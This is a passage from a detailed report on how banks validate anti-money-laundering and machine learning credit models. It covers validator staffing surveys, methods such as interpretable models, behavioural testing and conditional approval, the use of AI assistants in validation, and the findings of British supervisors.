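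Advisers differ in emphasis on which anti-money-laundering systems count as models. Stout's *Modernizing AML Transaction Monitoring Model Risk Management*, from a consultancy, suggests that basic alert thresholds may no longer qualify. Orman, writing for Bank Director, expects most of these systems to remain models. Both could be right, since many systems combine simple rules with statistical scores. A machine learning system like HSBC's is clearly a model. The difficult case is a simple rule whose cut-off an analyst chose by studying past customers, because that choice involved some statistics. Even if a bank decides that such a rule is not a model, somebody still has to check how many launderers it misses.

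### Who can check them?

SR 21-8 allowed the compliance department, the model risk group or some combination of the two to oversee these systems. The choice matters because the two groups tend to have different expertise. The Bank Policy Institute said that validators are experts on models but often not on money laundering, and argued that they should leave judgement of the overall programme to the compliance officer. The American Bankers Association said that banks usually make sure their evaluators hold a certificate in anti-money-laundering compliance. Many banks, especially small ones, hire outside validators for their expertise.

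Interpreting our bank's sample of 2,000 customers takes knowledge of both money laundering and statistics. A compliance officer can tell whether the two suspicious customers look like launderers. He may recognise, for example, a student whose account receives money from strangers and sends it abroad the same day. But he might conclude that the system works well because 99.9 per cent of the customers it didn't flag raise no suspicion. A statistician will see that recall could be as low as 12 per cent, but has to rely on the investigators' judgement that the two customers are suspicious, and may not know what kinds of laundering to look for among the rest.

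According to the Justice Department, U.S. Bank's chief compliance officer and its anti-money-laundering officer were lawyers with no previous experience in the field. In a 2009 memo asking for more staff, the anti-money-laundering officer wrote that 17 of 47 cases sampled below the cut-off had led to reports, and gave this as 26 per cent. The correct figure is 36 per cent, so the memo understated the problem. The bank also let the employee who managed the monitoring system write the system's validation, which another employee then signed.

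Vendor products also limit banks' access to the models they use. The core of HSBC's system is Google's proprietary software, but HSBC had about 170 people working on the project and could help train and adjust the models. Small banks are in a much weaker position. The American Bankers Association described them as largely captive to generic products, in which even minor changes are slow and expensive. It also said vendors are reluctant to disclose the structure of their models, which makes it more important to test the output.

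Bankers told the association that vendor systems carry less risk, because specialists build them and supervisors have often seen them before. That argument has some merit, but a vendor's advice may not suit the bank. U.S. Bank originally followed its vendor's recommendation to have its system produce a fixed number of alerts each month, regardless of how much suspicious activity there was.

Testing the output is also much harder here than in lending. A bank that buys a credit score whose method is secret can wait a year and compare the score with repayments, but it has no equivalent outcome to compare with a money-laundering score. If the product shows only alerts and not the underlying scores, the validator can't tell which customers were just below the cut-off. She can still draw a random sample of customers without alerts, because that requires only the bank's own records. This is the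 most expensive of the tests, and it requires experienced investigators to review the customers and enough statistical skill on her part to interpret what they find.

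## How short of skilled people are validation teams?

Banks say they have too few validators, and their figures mostly suggest a moderate shortage. For machine learning models, the shortage of skills is probably more serious than the shortage of staff, but it is much harder to measure. In every survey on the subject, managers rate their own departments, and none has tested what validators can do.

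### Talent and cost

The longest series of figures comes from the Risk Management Association (RMA), an association of about 1,600 financial institutions. American Banker's *Talent gap poses challenge as banks seek to validate their models* reports that 72 per cent of the 62 banks RMA surveyed in 2021 listed talent as a challenge to validation, the most common answer. RMA (2024) later surveyed 100 senior risk leaders, mostly at North American banks. ProSight (2026), the association that now runs the survey, repeated it shortly before the US agencies revised their guidance in April 2026. Its published summary does not give the number of respondents.

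| Survey | Respondents | Talent | Cost | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMA, 2021 | 62 | 72% | 63% | 9% |
| RMA, 2024 | 100 | 56% | 69% | 19% |
| ProSight, 2026 | not given | 55% | 69% | 18% |

The fall in the talent column is barely larger than chance could easily produce in samples this small, and the wording changed slightly, from challenges in validating models to barriers to doing more validation. Still, the figures show no sign that the shortage got worse as banks adopted more machine learning.

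"Talent" also covers more than machine learning. In 2024 banks were looking for people who model how changes in interest rates affect a bank's assets and debts. A bank that can't find one has a talent problem unrelated to machine learning. "Cost" suggests a capacity gap, because it implies that suitable people exist and the bank won't pay for them. But scarce people are expensive, so two banks in the same position could easily choose different answers.

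### Two developers for each validator

Headcounts are more informative. *The Risk Management Association Survey of Model Risk Management* (RMA, 2023) covers 53 firms that responded over three months from September 2022. The median was two developers per validator, ranging from 1 to 2.6 across banks of different sizes. Thomas Gregory, who designed the survey, said in an interview published by RMA (2023) that he was sure the ratio had been much higher in 2000. He had no figures for that year, but he is probably right, because the Federal Reserve did not issue SR 11-7 until 2011.

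Whether one validator for every two developers is enough depends on how fast each group works. Suppose our bank's five validators, who can complete about 28 validations a year, work alongside ten developers with the same working year. If a developer needs 16 weeks to produce a new model, the developers also finish about 28 a year, and the validators can just keep up if they ignore older models. If better software cuts the 16 weeks to 12, the developers finish 37 or 38, and about nine models a year go unvalidated. If the new models also take 12 weeks to validate instead of eight, the validators complete fewer than 19, and the number left unvalidated each year doubles.

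The ratio may be higher at large European banks. Deloitte's *EMEA Model Risk Management Survey 2025* (2025) covered 87 banks in Europe, the Middle East and South Africa between July and September 2025. Among banks with more than €100 billion in assets, the median bank had between 100 and 200 developers and between 20 and 50 validators, which implies roughly two to ten developers per validator.

RMA also asked in 2024 how many more validators banks needed, and the answers are the clearest measure of a capacity gap in any of the surveys. Banks with more than $250 billion in assets had 115 validators on average and said they needed another 18. This is a modest gap, about 14 per cent of the number they would like. The same proportion at our bank would be less than one person. The senior risk leaders who named the ideal number may have set it too high, since managers tend to want more staff.

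The capacity gap may have grown since then. ProSight reports that banks of every size lacked the staff they wanted in 2026, and that most also wanted more support staff. Risk.net, a trade news site, studied 44 banks for *Model Risk Benchmarking* (2026) and found their model risk departments were taking on more AI work with flat resources. Another article in the series, *From gatekeeper to coach*, mentions resource cuts.

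### How many validators work on AI models?

At 75 per cent of the banks in Deloitte's survey, and 65 per cent of the large ones, less than 5 per cent of validation staff worked on AI models. At a large bank with 50 validators, less than 5 per cent is at most two people. Almost all the small banks had ten validators or fewer, so for them it is less than half of one person's time.

A third of the banks did not use AI models, which partly explains the 75 per cent figure. But even if all of those banks are included in that figure, at least 63 per cent of the banks that did use AI had less than 5 per cent of their validators working on AI models.

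This figure doesn't necessarily show a shortage, because Deloitte does not report what share of the banks' models used AI. If 3 per cent of a bank's models do, then assigning 4 per cent of its validators to them is reasonable. The figure is more worrying as a sign of how few people may have practised on such models. If our bank has only one validator who knows boosted trees, nobody else on the team can check her work, and the bank loses the skill if she resigns.

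### Do managers know what their staff don't know?

A manager can count the models waiting for validation, but she will find it much harder to tell when a completed validation missed something, particularly if she trained on scorecards, as her validators did. Surveys of managers should therefore be fairly good at detecting staff shortages, though they may exaggerate them, and will tend to miss gaps in skill.

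The answers to Deloitte's questions on financial-crime models, which include fraud and anti-money-laundering models, give some support to this. Only 40 per cent of the banks that answered had dedicated staff with the expertise to validate these models, but just 17 per cent called limited expertise a significant problem. Some of the others may hire outside specialists or have good generalists. The most common complaint, from 57 per cent, was that the models' performance is hard to measure. Our bank's sample of 2,000 customers showed this difficulty, but a validator who knows how to draw and interpret such a sample can reduce it. Some of these banks may therefore be reporting a lack of skill as a problem with the models.

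Explainability was the most common difficulty in validating AI models in both RMA's 2022 survey, where the percentages imply that 25 of 36 firms named it, and ProSight's, where 67 per cent did. Among banks that used AI in Deloitte's survey, the share naming transparency and explainability as a significant challenge fell from 75 per cent in 2023 to 55 per cent two years later. The share naming skills fell only from 42 to 39 per cent. Banks may have come to understand their models much better with hardly any change in skills, or more of them may now be filing SHAP charts without understanding their models any better.

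In a 2024 RMA survey, 61 per cent of respondents said validating AI tools is no different from validating a classic model. They are right that a validator still has to check conceptual soundness, outcomes and monitoring. But someone who didn't know what hyperparameters are would give the same answer, so it doesn't show whether respondents have the skills to validate these tools. The survey's most direct evidence of a competence gap is RMA's remark that banks sometimes give staff work beyond their core competency, and that even fully staffed teams have gaps in their knowledge. RMA does not say how many banks this applies to.

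In 2024 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority asked about understanding more directly, in a survey of 118 financial firms, 50 of them British banks. Of the firms that used AI or planned to, 46 per cent said they had only a partial understanding of the AI technologies they used, and 34 per cent claimed a complete one. Nobody checked the claims of complete understanding, which is a bold claim for any firm to make about boosted trees. The regulators attributed the partial understanding largely to third-party products, so the 46 per cent figure reflects limited access to how those products work as well as limited skill. The low figure for third-party systems in the 2026 edition, mentioned earlier, is ambiguous for the same reason.

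In the 2024 survey, 25 per cent of firms also called a lack of talent a large constraint on their use of AI, and another 32 per cent called it a medium one. But the question was about adopting AI, so a firm with excellent validators and no developers would still report a lack of talent.

Commercial interests could instead lead Deloitte's survey to overstate the gaps, because Deloitte sells banks advice on model risk. But it also published reassuring results. Among the banks that used AI, 98 per cent considered their model risk framework at least somewhat adequate for it, though only 29 per cent considered it fully adequate. Regulators don't sell validation services, but the firms they question may not want to admit weaknesses to their supervisors.

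### AI tools outside the model inventory

A bank can also reduce its validators' workload by deciding that a tool is not a model. In RMA's 2022 survey, 90 per cent of the respondents with AI or machine learning tools listed them in the model inventory. By 2024 the share had fallen to 66 per cent. That year, 44 per cent said they always validated these tools and 12 per cent said they never did, which leaves 44 per cent in between.

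The fall is too large to be chance, although the two surveys had different respondents. RMA attributes it partly to banks still working out how generative AI, which produces text and images, compares with their other models. If so, many of the tools missing from inventories may be harmless. A program that drafts meeting minutes, for example, doesn't need eight weeks of validation. A missing fraud model would be serious, but RMA's figures don't separate the two kinds of omission.

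By 2026 many banks kept a separate inventory of AI systems. ProSight found that 59 per cent did so, up from 14 per cent a year earlier. Of all respondents, 42 per cent said they never validated the systems in a separate AI inventory, and 38 per cent did so only sometimes. Validation was more common for AI systems that banks classed as models, which 87 per cent validated at least sometimes. For AI systems classed as "non-model tools", 60 per cent did no validation.

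Whether validators test a system can therefore depend more on its label than on what it does. Suppose our bank buys a program that estimates applicants' income from their bank statements, and records it as an AI tool, so the validators never test it. They test the loan model, which uses that income to estimate the risk of default, and find nothing wrong. But if the program counts transfers between an applicant's own accounts as earnings, the loan model will approve people it should refuse.

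These figures don't show which gap is responsible, or whether there is one. A bank might leave a tool unvalidated because its validators are busy, because they don't know how to test it, or because it has sensibly decided that the tool doesn't matter. The revised US guidance also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), which gives banks a reason unrelated to staffing to keep separate registers. But if 40 models are due for validation and the validators can manage 28, moving the other 12 to another register removes the backlog without anyone validating them. None of the surveys covered whether banks do this.

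### Why are skilled validators hard to find?

In 2021 the main explanation for the shortage was competition for staff. American Banker reported that fintechs and big technology companies were drawing qualified candidates away from banks, which had to outsource more validation work. Chris Nichols of SouthState, an American regional bank, said models had become more complex, often relying on machine learning, just as more of the talent was going to technology companies. A representative of small banks also blamed the wave of resignations during the pandemic. That wave has passed, which may be one reason fewer banks now complain about a lack of talent.

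Validation teams also compete for staff with the model developers at their own bank. Both jobs need people who can fit boosted trees, and a bank with two developers for every validator has twice as many jobs building models as checking them. Many people would rather build a model than write a report on somebody else's. This competition is an inference, since the surveys don't report how many validators become developers or how pay compares between the two jobs. It probably matters most at small banks. A bank that can afford only one machine learning specialist is likely to have her build the models, and she then can't validate them independently.

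Validators' training is also a problem, because many studied econometrics, in which an analyst starts with a theory of what causes default and uses data to test a formula based on it. Gregory pointed out that machine learning finds whatever patterns exist in the data, without starting from a theory. An econometrician's skill at judging coefficients is therefore of little use with boosted trees. Gradient boosting was the most common type of model in the Bank of England's 2024 survey, with 32 per cent of all AI uses. But the surveys don't show what validators studied, so they can't be used to estimate how many would need retraining.

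The number of models has also grown, though survey results differ on how much. Moody's, in *The evolving model risk management landscape in banking*, reports that every bank in a survey of 79 people in January and February 2026 had more models than two years earlier. The number had risen by more than half at 9 per cent of retail banks and 17 per cent of investment banks. Moody's sells software for managing model risk, and Risk.net's white paper on the same survey, *MRM*, carries a notice that a third party paid for it. Deloitte found a large increase only at large banks, which had 365 models on average in 2025, excluding a few with more than 1,000. The number had fallen slightly at small and medium-sized banks. Some of the growth comes from better record-keeping, such as registering a spreadsheet that a bank has used for ten years, but validators still have to deal with these newly recorded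 models.

In *Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say*, Risk.net reports complaints that banks spend scarce resources validating models of limited importance. The revised US guidance allows banks to do less of this, and about 30 per cent of ProSight's respondents already did not validate their lowest-risk models. But ProSight warns senior managers in *The Model Risk Questions Senior Leaders Should Be Asking* that a more targeted approach does not automatically reduce the workload.

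If our bank stopped validating five minor scorecards a year, it would free 40 weeks of a validator's time, enough for five more standard validations or three 12-week ones. But the validator freed from checking scorecards might not know how to test boosted trees.

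## How have banks coped?

Some banks avoid the problem by keeping machine learning out of their most important decisions. Others restrict the models so that validators can understand them, test what the models do instead of examining how they work, or change who does the checking. Banks rarely publish their validation reports, so there is much more evidence of what they have tried than of how well it worked.

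### Keeping machine learning out of the final decision

Our bank could keep using its scorecard to decide on loans and have its validators fit the boosted trees to the same data as a challenger model. If the scorecard's AUC is 0.750 and the challenger's is 0.755, the scorecard misses very little. If the challenger reaches 0.790, the validators look for the reason, for example by fitting trees to the scorecard's errors. Suppose those trees keep separating out people under 25 with a store card. The developers can then add that interaction to the scorecard as a fourteenth number, which a validator can check like the other 13.

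An industry association described this kind of use in its *Response to discussion on machine learning for IRB models*, a reply to the EBA's 2021 paper. One member used a neural network as a challenger to a new model of default on unsecured retail loans. Others used machine learning to select features or to check a finished model's errors for patterns. An older Risk.net article, *Banks tout machine learning amid regulatory concerns*, reports that such challengers greatly cut the time and money banks spent complying with SR 11-7.

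A competence gap does less damage here. If a validator mistakes an overfitted challenger for a better model, the developers waste time, but the mistake doesn't cause the bank to make bad loans. But the restriction may cover less than it seems to. If a computer picks the scorecard's 12 features from 500 candidates, the validator can read the coefficients but still has to judge the selection. Also, the association's reply was about models for calculating capital. Elsewhere, some of its members used machine learning to accept borrowers, estimate what they could afford and detect fraudulent applications.

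The members said they held back because they were unsure what supervisors would accept and because there are few defaults among large companies. Their validators were not the main reason. If supervisors became more welcoming, banks might lift the restriction without having trained any validators. A challenger that keeps outperforming the main model also creates pressure to use it. The association said a significantly better challenger should ideally replace the main model, and the validators would then have to validate it after all.

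### Models that validators can read

A bank can let machine learning make the decision but restrict the form of the model. For example, a monotonic constraint allows the estimate to move in only one direction as a feature rises. A bank might use one to ensure that a higher income never raises the estimated risk. As the training algorithm builds each decision tree, it rejects any split on income that would give the higher-income side a higher value. It also limits the values further down the tree so that later splits can't break the rule. The model adds up the values from its trees, so its estimate follows the rule if every tree does.

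The validator then needs only a quick test to confirm that the developers switched the constraint on. A constraint on missed payments would also rule out the model 12*x*₁ − 10*x*₂ from the earlier example, because its second coefficient has the wrong sign. But some rules have exceptions, and a constrained model can't treat a suspiciously high income as a warning.

Sudjianto and Zhang, who draw on their experience at Wells Fargo, an American bank, recommend features with a consistent direction. They also recommend additive models with few interactions. For our bank, such a model would be

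log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *g*₀ + Σ *g*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *g*ⱼₖ(*x*ⱼ, *x*ₖ)

Here *g*₀ is a starting value, each *g*ⱼ is a curve for one feature and each *g*ⱼₖ is a surface for a pair of features. A scorecard has a straight line in place of each curve. Twelve features give 12 curves and up to 66 pairs, and the developers penalise complexity so that the model keeps only a few pairs. With five pairs, the validator has 17 charts to read instead of 8,000 leaf values. A boosting program can fit this model if the developers limit its trees to depth two, because such a tree can't combine more than two features.

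Suppose *g*₀ is −2.44, which corresponds to a risk of 8 per cent. An applicant gets +0.5 from the curve for missed payments, −0.3 from the curve for income, +0.2 from the surface for age and store cards, and nothing from the rest. Her total is −2.04, or a risk of 11.5 per cent, so the bank refuses her. These charts are the model itself, so unlike a SHAP chart, they involve no approximation. A validator can also use them to distinguish the two models that look the same under SHAP for a 22-year-old with a store card. The surface for age and store cards is flat in the model that adds the two effects, but not in the one that combines them.

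Sudjianto and Zhang also describe models that are readable only locally. A neural network built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, divides applicants into regions and applies an exact linear formula in each. A validator can read the formula for any one applicant, so she doesn't need LIME. But even a modest network can have thousands of regions, so she can't read the whole model this way.

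Sudjianto and Zhang describe inherently interpretable models as offering "high performance while maintaining interpretability". The comparisons of boosted trees with logistic regression suggest a rough limit on how much accuracy a bank gives up by using one. An additive model can reproduce any logistic regression on the same features, because a straight line is one possible curve. If the developers fit it well, it should rarely trail the boosted trees by more than logistic regression does, a gap that ranged from 0.003 to 0.060 in AUC. The loss would probably be trivial for a bank like Nykredit, but there was more to lose in Liashkov and colleagues' random test. The additive model's curves and pairs should recover part of the gap, but how much depends on the data. Sudjianto and Zhang advise banks to compare their model with both simpler and more complex ones, which would show our bank how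 much accuracy it gives up.

This response reduces what validators have to know. But they still have to read the charts, and in the 2024 experiment by Kaur and colleagues, people with charts of additive models answered no better than people with SHAP charts. Validators can see a strange curve in an additive model, but they still have to ask why it is there.

### Testing what the model does

A validator can study how a model behaves without reading its decision trees. Sudjianto and Zhang's tests for weak spots, noisy inputs and changed conditions work this way. Singapore's central bank covered similar methods in *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), its review of how banks manage AI. These include sensitivity analysis, checks on sub-populations and stress tests, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Singapore*.

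Suppose our validator has 20,000 held-out loans with known outcomes and randomly splits them into two halves. In the first half, she divides each of the 12 features into five bands and compares predicted with actual defaults for every combination of bands from two features, which gives 66 × 25 = 1,650 segments. If she flags each segment where a gap that large would occur by chance only one time in 100, she will flag about 16 even if the model is perfect, so she can't report a segment just because it was flagged.

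The worst segment is self-employed people who have recently moved house. The model predicted 32 defaults among its 400 loans, but 54 borrowers defaulted. She checks only that segment in the second half, where it again has 400 loans and 32 predicted defaults, and finds 52 actual defaults. That number is 3.7 standard deviations above the prediction, and because she has made only one comparison in this half, chance is a poor explanation. At this default rate of 13 per cent, the bank loses £258 per loan.

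She then tests whether the model reacts to noise. Applicants round their incomes, so she changes each income at random by up to 2 per cent and scores 10,000 applications again. If 300 decisions change, compared with 80 for the old scorecard, the trees are reacting to meaningless differences in income.

The last test asks what happens if the mix of customers changes. In the earlier group of 1,000 borrowers with an estimated risk of 8 per cent, 16 per cent of the self-employed and 6 per cent of salaried people defaulted. If *s* is the share of self-employed borrowers, then

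default rate = 0.16*s* + 0.06(1 − *s*) = 0.06 + 0.10*s*

When a fifth of this group are self-employed, the default rate is 8 per cent and the bank earns £72 per loan. When two fifths are self-employed, the default rate is 10 per cent and the bank loses £60 per loan. Lending to the group becomes unprofitable when the self-employed share passes about 31 per cent. The lending business can monitor that share every month without waiting for defaults.

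This calculation assumes that each group keeps defaulting at the same rate. In a recession those rates would rise, so the validator would also want to test the model on loans from a previous downturn, if the bank has kept the data.

For models that estimate an amount, Sudjianto and Zhang suggest split conformal prediction, a way to attach a margin of error to each output. To apply it to the program that estimates income from bank statements, a validator compares the program's estimates with the true incomes of 1,000 people whose data the developers did not use. If 90 per cent of the errors are below £4,000, she can attach a margin of £4,000 to new estimates and expect it to be wide enough about nine times in ten. That rate is an average over all customers, so if the program is accurate for salaried people and erratic for the self-employed, the margin will be too wide for the first group and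 too narrow for the second.

A validator can do all this without knowing why a particular tree splits where it does, so behavioural testing narrows the competence gap for credit models more than any chart can. It helps much less with money-laundering models, because the bank lacks data on outcomes. It also requires a fair amount of statistics, since a validator who didn't allow for 1,650 comparisons would report a dozen or more faults that don't exist. Software can save time by running the tests automatically, but a bank that runs the same tests on every model may end up with more reassuring paperwork and little real scrutiny.

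### Training, hiring and earlier involvement

Training gives validators the knowledge they lack, but it takes time. If all five of our validators spent 13 weeks learning to fit and test boosted trees, the bank would lose 65 of its 225 validator weeks that year, or about eight validations. Hiring data scientists is quicker, but one from a retailer may not realise that collections staff enter the amount recovered only after a borrower has defaulted. Consultants can fill the gap for a particular model, but they take their knowledge with them when they leave.

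The industry association told the EBA that some members train senior managers in the basics of machine learning and give them short summaries and simple charts. Banks expect detailed technical understanding mainly from the validators. This is sensible, because a board can't inspect decision trees, but people higher up are then unlikely to notice if the validators' understanding is poor.

A bank can also bring validators in while the developers are still building the model, which is when Sudjianto and Zhang argue validation should ideally begin. If our validator notices in the second month that one feature leaks the outcome, the developers can remove it in an afternoon, but by the eighth month they may have to rebuild the model and repeat the tests. She also learns how the model works from the developers, who know it best. Risk.net's *From gatekeeper to coach* describes this wider change in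 the validators' role.

Advising developers makes a validator less independent. Suppose she also suggests that the developers combine age with store cards, and they do. Six months later she has to judge whether that interaction is real or a coincidence among 40 borrowers, and she has a reason to hope it is real. The consultancy iason says validators keep their independence by avoiding "de facto co-development". In practice, they can point out faults but should leave the repairs to the developers. This is hard when the validator is the only person involved who has seen the problem before. According to Management Solutions (2025), another consultancy, the ECB's latest guide to internal models gives banks more specific options for keeping validators independent.

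One solution, which works at a large bank, is to have one validator advise the developers and another approve the model. A bank with only one machine learning specialist in its validation team must choose between having her advise the developers early, when her advice is most useful, and keeping her independent to review the model at the end.

Banks have published little about whether any of this makes validators better at finding faults. A bank could find out by running the planted-fault test before and after the training.

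### Approval with conditions

Validators who aren't sure about a model can approve it for limited use. iason says that validation reports normally record such conditions alongside the findings. For our bank's boosted trees, the validators might allow 2,000 loans in the first year instead of 10,000. If 12 per cent of borrowers default when the model predicted 8, the bank loses £384,000 instead of £1.92 million. The cap limits losses even if nobody at the bank understands what is wrong with the model, so it is especially useful when skilled validators are scarce.

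The validators would also set a trigger for stopping. Defaults take a year to appear, so they might use missed payments in the first three months. Suppose 3 per cent of borrowers normally miss a payment in that period. Among 1,000 new borrowers, the bank would expect 30 to do so, with a standard deviation of 5.4. If true risk is 50 per cent higher than the model estimates, and early missed payments rise in proportion, it would expect 45. A trigger at 40 would then catch the problem about four times in five, and would raise a false alarm about 4 per cent of the time if the model was sound. A trigger at 50 would raise fewer false alarms but would usually miss the problem.

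Once the trigger goes off, the bank needs another way to make decisions. The old scorecard is the obvious fallback, but it won't run if the bank has dropped a question it needs from the application form because the new model didn't need the answer. Somebody also has to keep monitoring the scorecard, which adds to the validators' work.

Many banks seem poorly prepared for model failures. *Model Risk Benchmarking* found that many of the 44 banks in its study had no documented failure plans for their most important models, and that checks were thorough before launch but responses afterwards were improvised. This fits what banks told ECB Banking Supervision at its workshops.

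The headline of American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* overstates the result of a 2026 survey of 230 American bankers by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance services. When asked where their bank was least prepared for AI risk, 34 per cent chose the procedures for shutting a model down and 38 per cent chose reporting failures to regulators. A bank can have a shutdown procedure and still consider it the weakest part of its preparations.

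Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the FDIC, which insures American bank deposits, told American Banker that switching off a model while it is screening payments, with no fallback, would be an operational incident. Meghji recommended taking gradual steps before stopping a model completely, such as slowing it down and restricting it so that people review its decisions.

Conditions limit the damage from a mistake but do not make validators better at finding it. They also give validators time to learn more about the model, which helps only if they use it. If the cap expires after a year and the validators have learned nothing more, they are likely to approve the model because nothing has gone wrong yet. A year with low unemployment is weak evidence of how the model will perform in a recession.

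### When internal audit does the digging

At some banks, auditors may be the first independent people to examine a machine learning model closely. Five staff members at UniCredit, an Italian bank, set out a procedure for doing this in *Audit Program on Artificial Intelligence (AI)-driven Credit Risk Models* (De Palma, Di Maria and colleagues, 2025). They call the second line's oversight of machine learning credit models "currently limited" and explain that validators have concentrated on the models banks use to calculate capital, because regulation requires it. A model that only helps to decide on loans may get less attention. These are their own views about banks in general, and they give no figures, but they are well placed to know.

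Under their procedure, if the validators have not assessed a model, the auditors examine everything from its design and data to its use and monitoring. If they have, the auditors either challenge the most important parts or rely on the validators' work. De Palma and colleagues stress that an audit is no substitute for proper validation.

Several of the auditors' tests are similar to a validator's, such as comparing the model with a logistic regression or a single small decision tree. The auditors can also rebuild the model with fewer features, or with only the simplest ones.

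Another test measures how early a model signals a default. For each borrower who defaulted, the auditors find the month in which the model's risk estimate jumped most and count the months from then until the default. In one illustration, the machine learning model's estimate starts rising almost a year before the default, and the traditional model's only two months before. But the test uses only borrowers who defaulted, and a model that often raised its estimate for everyone would also give many early warnings. The auditors should therefore count how often the same jump occurred among customers who repaid.

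They also worked through a check for overfitting, using boosted trees and public records of 1,000 German borrowers. The AUC was 72.0 per cent on the training data and 69.3 per cent on the 200 people held back, a relative fall of 3.7 per cent, which is below the usual alarm level of 5 to 10 per cent. They then drew 100 random groups of 100 people from those 200. The AUC was more than 5 per cent below the training figure in 36 of the groups, and more than 10 per cent below it in 12. They concluded that there was no strong evidence of overfitting.

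That conclusion is correct, but the test had little chance of detecting overfitting. If about 60 of the 200 people were bad risks, as in the full dataset, the standard error of the AUC is about four percentage points, so the true AUC for new borrowers could plausibly be anywhere from 61 to 78 per cent. Drawing 100 groups from the same 200 people adds no information about other borrowers. The example is an illustration, and De Palma and colleagues say that more recent loans make a better test. But an auditor who followed the steps without knowing about standard errors could clear a badly overfitted model.

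The procedure therefore moves the competence gap to internal audit, the third line. De Palma and colleagues say auditors need specialised training, practical experience and the same computing environment as the developers. A bank that can't find a machine learning specialist for its validation team may struggle to find one for audit. Auditors are also supposed to check the validators, so if they do the validation themselves, nobody independent is left to check it.

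### AI assistants

Ordinary automation already saves validators time. At a conference session in July 2026, Santander UK's head of internal validation, Dorothee Ancira, described software that gathers the information for a validation and drafts a first report listing the data to examine and the tests to run. Carlos Diaz of the consultancy McKinsey said many banks with such automation report that validations are 20 to 30 per cent faster. *Agentic AI set to drive end-to-end automation of MRM workflows*, a sponsored article on Risk.net, covered the session.

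If our bank cut its eight-week validations by 20 to 30 per cent, its five validators could complete between 35 and 40 a year instead of 28, which at best would clear all 40 models due. But McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI* estimates that automation can cut development time by 20 to 40 per cent, as well as validation time by 30 to 50 per cent. At that rate, our ten developers, who now finish about 28 models a year, would finish between 35 and 47. McKinsey advises banks on such projects, and its figures don't measure how many faults the validators find.

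Newer tools use language model agents to carry out parts of the validation. *Agentic AI Systems Applied to tasks in Financial Services* (2025) describes a system in which one agent checks the model's documentation against the bank's modelling guide, another rebuilds the model with the same hyperparameters to see whether the results match, and a third assesses conceptual soundness. The researchers checked every output by hand, and a bank that did the same would save much less time.

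An AI assistant can easily be given too much credit in model validation. In *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation*, Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026) created six versions of an artificial credit scorecard containing five faults in total. Ordinary automated checks found three of them, and the other two could be found only by reading the evidence. In one of those two, the developers had described the model's calibration as acceptable, although one segment had 45 defaults against 20 expected.

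Five simple scripts then acted as an assistant. One gave the ideal answers, and the other four each had a flaw. The table shows the ideal script and three of the flawed ones.

| What the script did | Versions judged correctly | Faults found | Faults found beyond the automated checks | False developer claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the ideal answers | 6 of 6 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
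| Repeated the automated checks | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Asked for more evidence every time | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Believed the developers | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 3 of 3 |

None of the three flawed assistants found anything new, and one endorsed every false claim by the developers, yet all three would look moderately useful and equally good to a bank that read only the first two columns of results. When Ahmadi Achachlouei added a check of each segment's defaults to the ordinary software, the score of the script that repeated the automated checks rose from four correct versions to five, although the script itself had not changed.

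The experiment used no language model, so it tested the scoring method, not the ability of current AI. A capable model might well notice that there were 45 defaults when the developers expected 20. The bank would need to compare the model's findings with those of the automated checks to know whether the model had added anything.

Ahmadi Achachlouei also gives a formula for the hours an assistant must save on each validation to pay for itself:

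*h* = (*C*/*N* + *c*)/*r*

*C* is the fixed cost, *N* the number of validations, *c* the extra cost of each one and *r* the cost of an hour of staff time. With a fixed cost of $100,000, an extra $100 per validation and staff at $150 an hour, the assistant must save 67 hours per validation to break even if the bank does ten validations, but only 14 if it does 50. For our bank, which does 28, it must save about 24 hours. That is modest for an eight-week job, but any time staff spend checking and correcting the assistant's work must be subtracted from the hours saved. Small banks with few models are the least likely to recover the cost, although they have the most to gain from extra expertise.

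Showing that an assistant is reliable takes more testing than a bank might expect. If it makes no serious errors in 12 independent trials, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent at the same confidence level takes 299 trials without a serious error.

Errors are especially likely to go unnoticed if developers and validators use the same assistant. An assistant that misses a leaked column while helping to build a model may well miss it again while helping to validate the model. Ancira warned against using exactly the same tools for development and validation, and compared it to having one analyst do both jobs.

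The revised American guidance leaves out generative AI, so banks have to set their own controls on AI assistants. *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?* reports that Bank of America and Goldman Sachs were validating assistants such as Copilot by default before the guidance changed. *Model Risk Benchmarking* found that few banks let one language model approve another without a person involved.

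Human review is a safeguard only if reviewers look for mistakes. WatersTechnology's *Few banks formally evaluate GenAI human-in-the-loop controls*, which draws on the same study, reports that only one in five banks use tools to monitor whether human review of generative AI works. Four of the six largest international banks that answered did so, using measures such as how many errors reviewers detect. These figures cover all uses of generative AI, not just validation. Our bank could similarly record how often its validators change the assistant's drafts. If they stop making changes, the bank could put a deliberate error in the next draft to check whether they are still reading closely or the drafts have simply improved.

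## What have supervisors found, and can they judge these models themselves?

Supervisors have published far more about what they want banks to do than about what they have found banks doing. The most useful account of actual practice comes from Britain. Its firmest findings are about policies and registers, and it doesn't cover whether validators understand the models they approve.

### What British supervisors saw

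The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, has applied its model risk principles (SS1/23) since 17 May 2024. On 20 and 22 October 2025, it met 21 firms to discuss machine learning (PRA, 2025). The slides from those meetings, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (PRA, 2025), combine observations of banks, research by Bank of England staff and general advice. The table separates these three kinds of material.

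| Subject | What supervisors saw in banks | What the PRA concluded or advised |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of models | Some inventories did not match the bank's own policy | Challenge the rankings, and consider the combined risk of similar models |
| Monitoring | Policies often tied frequency to a model's rank but mostly set no numerical limits | Six-month intervals may be too long; set measurable triggers for a new validation |
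| Routine tests | No specific finding | Their assumptions often fail, so choose tests that suit the data |
| Explainability tools | No specific finding, beyond the fact that their use is common | They are "likely to mislead" about which features matter |
| Choice of method | No specific finding | A simpler method may be better if machine learning adds little accuracy |

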